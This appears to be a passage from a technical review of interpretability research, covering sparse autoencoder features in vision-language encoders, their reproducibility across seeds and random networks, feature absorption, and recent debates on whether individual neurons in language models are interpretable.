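In all these models, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap. Two images are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text. Training can leave this gap because it mainly rewards placing the right caption closer to the image than the wrong ones. For example, if every image vector is (3, s) and every text vector is (−3, t), where s and t represent the content, the dot product of an image and a text is s·t − 9. The −9 is the same for all captions, so it doesn't affect which one matches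 best.

Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated a modality score for each feature, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and on text. A feature that averages 0.9 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.9. In all four models, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. The split is sharper when each feature is weighted by its average activation. They describe almost all the features as single-modality, but they chart the scores without giving an exact share.

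A feature can fire only on images or only on text even though its direction has little to do with the gap between image and text vectors. Researchers tested this by projecting vectors onto each feature's direction and measuring how well the result separated images from text. Many of the most active features separated them almost perfectly, but a substantial number did little better than chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2.

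They attribute this to how the encoder selects features, keeping only the most active ones. Suppose a direction for dogs gives 0.60 on pictures of dogs and 0.50 on captions about them, and a feature needs 0.55 to be kept. The feature then fires only on pictures, although the direction responds almost equally to both. Counting the features that fire on both could therefore greatly underestimate how much meaning pictures and captions share.

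To find image features and text features that work together, the researchers defined a bridge score for every pair:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The score linking image feature i to text feature j multiplies two numbers. The first is the average, across image-caption pairs, of feature i's activation on the image times feature j's activation on the caption. The second is the cosine similarity between the two features' directions. If the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.5, the score is 0.2. One image feature for surfboards has high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions, so the links are not simply one to one.

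The bridge score is useful for exploring a dictionary, but the published links are selected examples, so they do not show what share of features have a good partner. The score also favours common features, because a feature that is active on most pictures is often active alongside any given text feature.

### Common features survive retraining

Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained five dictionaries of 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP 2 vectors, changing only the random starting point. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched the features one to one in the way that maximized the average similarity between matched directions, which was still only 0.16.

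But 512 features account for about 99% of all activation, and the average for those alone was 0.92. The other 3,584 must therefore have averaged about 0.05 or less, so their directions were nearly at right angles to their partners'.

Similarly, shifting the ratio of images to text in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5 changed the numbers of image and text features but left the most active features much the same.

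Rare features can be meaningful. Some responded to yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, while common ones responded to things like "red" or "two women". The striking examples in other dictionaries, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, also respond to specific things that rarely come up. In these encoders, however, such features are the least likely to reappear when someone trains the dictionary again. The most reproducible features are also the most strongly tied to either images or text.

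### Whether the two directions differ

The split between image and text features could arise because the encoder represents a concept along two directions, or because the autoencoder divides a single direction between two features. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on images and another on text. For each of 65 COCO categories, they found the feature in each dictionary that best picked out the category. The directions of the two features had an average cosine similarity of 0.49, or an angle of about 61°. Some of this difference could be noise from training two dictionaries, but directions differed less between two dictionaries trained on the same kind of input.

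They also proved that if a dictionary is large enough, the most accurate solution for very sparse data gives each direction its own feature, even when two directions represent the same concept. Using one feature for both is less accurate. The best single direction lies halfway between the two and leaves (1 − ρ)/2 of each vector's squared length unexplained, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two original directions. At ρ = 0.49, that is about 26%.

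A similarity of 0.49 still allows a lot of shared meaning. Two directions of length 1 could have a common part of length 0.7, with the rest specific to images or text. This would fit Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding of features that fire on different inputs but point in related directions.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that the ordinary autoencoder hides features that images and text share. They added a small reward for activating the same features on an image and its caption. Across six encoders, most features then responded to both images and text. A few very active features responded to only one of the two and explained most of the modality gap.

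Removing all the single-modality features nearly closed the gap. This barely affected how well five of the encoders matched images with captions, but it hurt the smaller CLIP model more. The reward itself reduced the variance explained only slightly, from 86% to 84% in the smaller CLIP model and by about one percentage point or less in the others.

The reward was tested on artificial data with known directions to check that it does not invent shared features. When a concept had different directions in the two modalities, autoencoders trained with and without the reward recovered the directions equally well. When the directions were identical, the ordinary autoencoder, trained without the reward, did much worse, with a matching score of 0.29 compared with 0.52. An ordinary autoencoder can therefore learn separate features for each modality even when the concept has the same direction in both.

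Lee and colleagues got different results in their own artificial tests. An ordinary shared dictionary did well when the directions were identical, but when the directions differed, increasing the reward made the recovered ones less accurate. They also compared methods on real CLIP vectors by matching COCO images with captions using only the features' activations. Ordinary shared features ranked the right caption first for 6% of images, and features trained with the reward did so for 5%. Separate dictionaries whose features the researchers paired after training reached 16%, with slightly lower reconstruction error.

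The two groups used different types of autoencoder and different artificial data, so neither test resolves the question for real encoders. Their results would be compatible if many concepts have a shared part and their remaining parts are similar to one another, because a few single-modality features could then represent those remaining parts. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary split by modality can always be replaced by an unsplit one with better alignment, though the replacement may not describe what the encoder does more accurately.

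### SPARC: one set of features for three encoders

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses one autoencoder for three models, CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and the image model DINOv2, and requires them to activate the same features. The autoencoder has its own encoder and decoder for each model, so a SPARC feature is a numbered slot with a separate direction in each model.

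Two mechanisms link the slots:

- **Joint selection:** For an image and its text, SPARC adds up the three encoders' scores for each of 8,192 features and keeps the 64 with the highest totals. All three must use those features.
- **Cross-reconstruction:** Training also asks the activations from each encoder to rebuild the vectors of the other two.

Suppose only one feature may be active. Feature A scores 3 from DINOv2, 2 from CLIP's image encoder and −1 from its text encoder, while feature B scores 1 from each. A is selected because its scores add up to 4 and B's add up to 3, even though B has the higher text score. ReLU then sets A's text activation to 0, so the text has no active feature.

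To test whether a feature stands for the same thing in each encoder, the researchers took the 50 test images that most activated it in each one and counted their labels. For each label, they compared the two counts, then divided the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. If one encoder's images show 40 dogs and 10 cats and the other's show 30 dogs, 10 cats and 10 cars, the overlap is (30 + 10 + 0) / (40 + 10 + 10), or 0.67.

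| Selection of features | Cross-reconstruction | Features active in all three encoders | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 84% | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 98% | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 44% | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 86% | 0.17 |

The bottom row is a poor baseline for how much the encoders share. Without either mechanism, SPARC amounts to three unrelated autoencoders, so nothing makes feature 500 in one correspond to feature 500 in another. A fairer baseline would match similar features after training, as Lee and colleagues did.

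Joint selection also makes high overlap easier to achieve. A feature can be active for a text only if it was selected using the combined scores of the text and its image. The top 50 examples for text and for images therefore come from the same limited pool. If a feature fires only on examples whose images show dogs, both lists will consist of dog examples even if the text activations are noisy.

The advantage was much smaller when the features were used to locate named objects in COCO photographs. With DINOv2, the average overlap with the object's true outline was 0.143 for joint selection and 0.129 for separate selection. CLIP's ordinary similarity score achieved 0.157. Single SPARC features were also slightly worse at predicting labels than single features from three unlinked autoencoders, particularly for text.

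### The structured autoencoder

Liao and colleagues' structured autoencoder, from July 2026, is also meant to learn features that agree across text and images, but it doesn't require text and images to activate the same features. They trained it inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B rather than on an encoder like CLIP. Its extra penalties apply only to image patches.

The method first groups patches into regions, using their positions and how strongly they attend to one another. One penalty discourages a feature from firing in several regions. A feature active on one patch in a single region gets a penalty of 1² = 1, while a feature active on one patch in each of three regions gets 3² = 9. The other penalty encourages patches within a region to share features. One feature active on four patches gets a penalty of √4 = 2, while four different features, each active on one patch, get a total of 4.

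At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.52 to 0.59. This gain is partly circular, because the test defines regions in the same way as the penalties. The dictionary still explained more than 99% of the variance while using about 180 to 215 active features instead of 256. The variance figure may make both versions look better than they are, since Delisle and Tan found that a few extreme values dominate the variance in a related Qwen model.

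The images and texts that activate a feature also agreed slightly more often, but fewer features responded to both:

| Layer | Agreement among features with both descriptions: ordinary → structured | Agreeing features among all described: ordinary → structured |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

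By the measure in the right-hand column, truly multimodal features became less common at three of the four layers. At layer 10, the share of features that respond only to images rose from 19% to 50%. The method therefore makes the remaining multimodal features slightly cleaner but does not make a typical feature more likely to be multimodal.

### Whether required sharing is evidence about the model

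SPARC gives DINOv2 features in common with CLIP's text encoder, even though DINOv2 was trained without captions. This makes the problem with required sharing especially clear. The shared features show that the two encoders carry related information, which linear maps can align when given matching pairs, but they don't show that DINOv2 connects pictures with words.

The same caution applies to CLIP, although its training gives a better reason to expect shared directions. If an autoencoder is rewarded during training for using one feature for both an image and its caption, the number of shared features partly reflects the strength of that reward. The accuracy lost by sharing features is more informative. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that this loss was small, which suggests that CLIP's vectors at least permit a largely shared description. A split description could still be just as accurate,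 and Papadimitriou and colleagues found one with an ordinary autoencoder.

Training SPARC on pictures paired with random captions would be a useful control. If the label overlap stayed high, it would mostly reflect SPARC's joint selection of features for the picture and caption. Another test would be to give the trained autoencoder only a caption, so that the picture could not influence which features became active.

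The Golden Gate Bridge feature avoids this problem because it came from an autoencoder trained only on text. A similar test for CLIP would be to train a dictionary on captions alone, correct for the average difference between text and image vectors, and count how many of the dictionary's features fire on matching photographs.

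## Whether features belong to the model or to the dictionary

SPARC's joint selection can obviously create shared features during training, but any sparse autoencoder can produce features that reflect its own training more than the model. A feature might be easy to describe only because the text contains a simple pattern, and another training run might not produce it at all. Researchers check for these problems by changing one part of the setup, such as the model's weights or the autoencoder's initialization, and seeing whether the results change.

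### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers that had learned nothing about language. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | Weights |
|---|---|
| Trained | The normal model |
| Untrained | The model before its first training step |
| Randomised | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
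| Randomised, embeddings kept | The same, except for the learned tables that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Noise control | The normal model, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

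Features from trained and random networks scored about equally well, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The paper shows the averages only in charts, but it prints 16 randomly drawn features for several versions of the largest model. Those from the trained model average 0.85, and those from the untrained model average 0.84. A feature for the word "vegetables" in a randomised network scored 0.96, as high as a trained model's feature for numbers used as identifiers in formal documents.

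An autoencoder can find a "vegetables" feature in a random network because the network still gives the same word a similar vector each time. The noise control removes this link between words and vectors.

Heap and colleagues propose two hypotheses for why random networks look so orderly:

- **The order comes from the text.** If the input is a sparse sum of directions, written Dz, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives WDz. This is the same sparse sum along different directions, so random weights can preserve the structure.
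- **Random networks add order of their own.** When the researchers passed structureless noise through a small random network, an autoencoder could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured data.

They found some support for both and did not settle which matters more.

The features themselves did differ between the trained and untrained models. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activations spread across different tokens, with 0 meaning that it fired on a single token. For the printed features from layers 16 to 28, the average is 0.52 in the trained model and 0.09 in the untrained one. The trained model's features have lower fuzzing scores in these layers, 0.79 compared with 0.87. Each group has only eight features, but the paper's charts also show features becoming more abstract with depth in the trained model and not in the untrained one. A high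 fuzzing score may therefore just mean a feature is simple.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the ICLR 2026 version has the narrower title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them.

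The result weakens evidence from average description scores, including many of the comparisons between features and neurons, but it matters less for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The bridge's Chinese and English names have no tokens in common, and a photograph has no text tokens, so we wouldn't expect a random network to represent them along one direction. The tests in other languages and on photographs were small, but they are better evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet learned something about the bridge than a high fuzzing score would be.

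### Training again from a different starting point

An autoencoder starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the model, the data and its order the same.

Like Papadimitriou and colleagues, they matched the features of two dictionaries one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total similarity of 1.65. Taking the best pair first would pair A1 with B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0.

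Paulo and Belrose matched the features of different dictionaries twice, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

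Several choices affected the overlap:

- Larger dictionaries and those with more active features per token had less overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap for GPT-2, using L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries.

These trends leave it uncertain how stable Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries are. The dictionaries are far larger than any that Paulo and Belrose tested, which suggests less overlap, but they were trained with an L1 penalty, which suggests more.

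Unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had good descriptions, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. The closest feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

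Seed dependence is a problem for claims about one named feature, and for claims that a model lacks a concept because one dictionary has no feature for it. It does not undermine estimates of the share of features that are clean, because a second dictionary could contain different clean features but just as many of them.

### Are the unstable features important?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in defence of the method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of the others or in almost none.

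This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and came from a different model. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the decoder's directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoder's weights to match too.

Removing stable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their firing less often. Many unstable features respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

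Unstable features also tended to cover the same region of the activation space in every run, though their individual directions changed. For example, suppose one dictionary has features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The features in each dictionary are at right angles to one another and span the same space. But no feature in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so all six would count as unshared.

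This suggests that much of the variation between runs comes from dividing the same information differently, so the information may belong to the model even if the individual features do not. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs. These explained nearly as much variance as ordinary dictionaries, so a dictionary can be made more stable without losing much accuracy.

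### Safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The only check for Claude 3 Sonnet is informal. Anthropic published lists of safety-related features from its smallest and largest dictionaries. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* searched the largest dictionary's list for counterparts to 22 features from the smallest and found seven.

Some matches were close, such as two features for biological weapons, but others were loose. For example, the author paired a feature for people deceiving others with one for things that seem harmless but are dangerous. Features for phishing attacks, political revolution and criticism of either political side had no counterpart on the list. The author concluded that the method does not find a consistent set of features, and that the seed might determine whether it finds an important one.

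A commenter replied that the list was not exhaustive, and saw an 80% chance that someone with access to Anthropic's feature browser could find counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The author accepted that the list might be incomplete, but wondered how Anthropic had chosen it, since some of its features came in matched pairs.

The reply is convincing. The tally covers only the examples Anthropic listed, and a selection from 34 million features can easily omit a counterpart that exists. Seven of 22 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many features recur. The dictionaries also differ in size, so a broad feature could have split into several narrower ones. Comparing the features' directions would be a much better test, but only Anthropic can do that.

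The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. Another commenter reported that an autoencoder trained only on chess data learned only chess features, and suggested that to find a particular feature, one should train on plenty of text that contains it.

### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Even a feature that reappears in every run can miss some cases it should detect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that identify a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known.

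In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seemed to stand for words that start with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. Feature 1085's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a simple classifier used to recognise S-words, about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter.

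The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off feature 1085 had a far greater effect on the answer than switching off any other feature. When they removed the S-word component from feature 1085's direction before switching it off, the effect disappeared. The narrow feature had absorbed the general feature's role for this word.

The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to fold one concept into another concept's feature. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing the word "short" with one feature for each direction gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two can rebuild the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the letter, and an S feature that does not activate on that word. Chanin and colleagues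 proved that this arrangement lowers the loss whenever one concept always implies another.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an autoencoder that might learn one feature for India and another for everything Asian except India. Someone who saw only the second feature's strongest examples would probably call it "Asia" and miss the exception.

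Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The share of words missed varies by feature. Feature 6510 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. With that score, it would have missed 32% of S-words if it never fired on any other word, and fewer if it did. Some of those misses may have causes other than absorption.

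*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures absorption by looking for words on which a letter's main features fail and other features compensate. If this happened for three of ten words starting with S, the rate would be 30%. But these rates come from spelling and may not apply to concepts such as landmarks.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason dictionaries differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training worsens absorption but makes dictionaries more alike.

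### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained model but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Recognising a concept | Editing a fact |
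|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random ones | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The recognition test uses the single feature that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes features to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

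Descriptions for the autoencoder whose directions stayed near random ones also scored nearly as well, at 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests does not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests and do not conclude that the method fails.

The baselines are only partly random. "Near" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a direction can qualify and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When only the decoder is restricted, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and the description test depends only on when it fires. Only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7 when the encoder's directions were fixed instead.

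No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test. In the paper's summary, the fully trained version did significantly better than the best baseline for each test in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognition and 20 of 30 on editing. The comparisons used three training runs of each version.

Some of the tests are also poor at telling autoencoders apart. On Llama 3 8B, one restricted autoencoder explained none of the variance but scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version, so a small gap on that test is weak evidence about whether the features are meaningful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the tests in SAEBench and found that two others were so unreliable that researchers should stop using them, and that the rest were noisier than people had assumed.

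### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers should also compare dictionaries with methods that need no autoencoder. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss in their survey, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Subtracting the model's average activity in one language from its average in another gave a direction that scored 84.5, while the same method applied to features scored 42.3. The two approaches used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. The survey also reports that features' advantage in classification shrank when researchers used stronger baselines.

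The evidence on steering is still disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, a reply to an earlier benchmark in which simple methods had performed best. Templeton and colleagues also found that features did better in a small comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, but they started from cases where features had worked.

Even if simple methods steer better, they require someone to choose a concept and collect examples of it first. With a dictionary, researchers can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as errors in code. This makes dictionaries useful for exploration, but it does not show that their features are the model's own units.

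### What it means to say that a model has a feature

"The model has a feature for X" sometimes means only that one dictionary contains a feature that fires on X. Examples from the whole range of activations can support this weaker claim. The stronger claim is that the model represents X along the feature's direction, which requires evidence that does not depend on a single dictionary. The feature should reappear in dictionaries trained with other seeds, and a dictionary trained on a random network should not contain an equally good one. Reappearing is not enough, because a stable feature can still have the wrong description.

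In the strongest sense, a feature belongs to the model if the model uses it in its ordinary work. Activation tests and steering can both give the expected result without establishing this. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction that combines one part that tracks the concept, but that later layers don't use, with another that can change the output but is normally inactive. The direction's activation therefore follows the concept, and steering changes the output, although the model normally never connects the two parts.

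Even switching the feature off on ordinary text can mislead. If the model has a second route to the same answer, switching off a feature it uses may not change the output.

The tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature don't show that it is Claude 3 Sonnet's only direction for the bridge, or that another dictionary would divide the model's knowledge of San Francisco in the same way.

### Controls on multimodal features

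Researchers have run few of these controls on models that take images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders at four layers of CLIP's image encoder by inspecting images that activated rare features at several strengths. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 represented clearer concepts than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers reported no scores for this comparison. It also could not test whether features respond to text tokens, because the image encoder does not receive them.

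In the seed test on SigLIP 2, which takes both images and text, only the most active features reappeared reliably. For multimodal language models, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* compared autoencoders initialized from text dictionaries with autoencoders initialized from random weights. This tests how much starting from a text dictionary helps, but not whether the same features return under a new seed.

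There is clearer evidence that the *share* of multimodal features depends on the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested autoencoders on the same four kinds of encoder as Papadimitriou and colleagues. Standard autoencoders again mostly learned separate features for images and text. On the same encoders, a type based on matching pursuit found many more features that responded to both. This type chooses features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The early steps tended to account for what was specific to images or to text, which left the shared content for later steps.

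Heap's control would be especially useful for LLaVA-NeXT, where Lanza and colleagues labelled 2.6% of the features they examined as multimodal. Someone could randomise the language model's weights, train a new dictionary and repeat the count. A random network should have almost no features that respond to both a word and a picture of what the word names. If the result were still about 2.6%, the original count would mostly reflect how the descriptions were written and compared.

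## Reading neurons or whole activations instead

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too entangled to interpret. In 2026, several groups rechecked this with newer models and better tools. If most neurons are interpretable, researchers could study the model's own units and avoid the unstable features and unexplained error that come with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Another group trained a language model to describe a whole activation vector in words instead of looking for interpretable units.

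### The estimate that 90% have one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote both the 2021 study of CLIP's neurons and OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons in GPT-2 XL. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have a single main job, including many that also do minor, related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The 2023 study had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

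A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current language models, a neuron computes its activation from the residual stream vector x with two learned vectors, g and u:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU works as a gate, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero. If g·x is 3, the activation a is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and about −5.7 when u·x is −2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector w by a and adds the result to the residual stream, so its positive and negative poles push the model in opposite directions. The two poles can also respond to quite different inputs.

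The 90% is therefore a share of poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and in many of those neurons the two jobs would differ.

Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes. One neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weak ones also include other voyages and steam engines. The figure also depends on whether "strong" means a percentile or a fraction of the maximum. If a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens and only 40 activations exceed half its maximum, a rater who looks at the top 1% sees those 40 and 60 weaker ones. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

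The rater must also decide what counts as one thing, such as whether to count two closely related idioms in different languages together. Cammarata is lenient about concepts that grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to it. A stricter rater could count the spelling and the phrase as two things.

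Mistakes by the auditing tools can also make neurons look less interpretable than they are. One tool explained activations using only the preceding text, so it listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects changes in the model, the tools and the standard for passing. The 2023 test required GPT-4's description to predict activations token by token, which is a much harder standard to meet than having one main job. Running the new audit on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the rise comes from the change of model.

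### Retrained image models

The essay's evidence from images comes from InceptionV1, the model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

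Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, because the smallest versions should then mix them the most.

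This tests superposition better than a single audit does, because it varies the supposed cause. It also removes one well-known example, since networks of the same size can have either messy or readable neurons. But "easy to interpret" is still a person's judgment, and an image classifier has a much narrower task than a language model.

Cammarata also rejects another early example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and is not aware of another published circuit of that kind.

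### Sparsity, jobs and descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on strong activations, which gives some support to judging neurons by them.

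To count a neuron's functions, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire in each context and which later neurons used its output, then grouped contexts with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

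A mode is defined by what the neuron does in the network, so texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode. A neuron with one mode can therefore have top examples that look unrelated to a reader.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
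- **Simulation:** The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If perfect predictions would undo 8 units of damage, the descriptions undid about 5.8.
- **Writing new text:** From the description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

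Random text is an easy contrast for neurons, as it is for features. The written passages are better evidence that a description identifies what drives the neuron most, but they cannot show whether the neuron also responds to something the description leaves out. Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests because it checks whether the predicted activation strengths are accurate enough for the rest of the model to use.

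Tigges and colleagues also include baselines with random directions. A claim about neurons in particular needs these baselines, because people in the BERT study found a pattern in random directions as often as in neurons. If random directions had equally few modes and equally good descriptions, the results would be little evidence that neurons are special.

### How many neurons a token needs

The 2.9% result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. In four families of ordinary models without experts, the share fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

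| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if 90% of the neurons in the largest version were clear, fully explaining one token would still involve 286,000 neurons. Far fewer may be enough to explain a particular behaviour.

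The 92.2% also leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not alter. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Splitting a model into experts also makes selectivity harder to measure. If the router sends one expert only computer code, a neuron in that expert will look specialised in code even if it would also fire on ordinary prose. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

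### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for one simple task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents", for which it should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set each of the others to its average activation.

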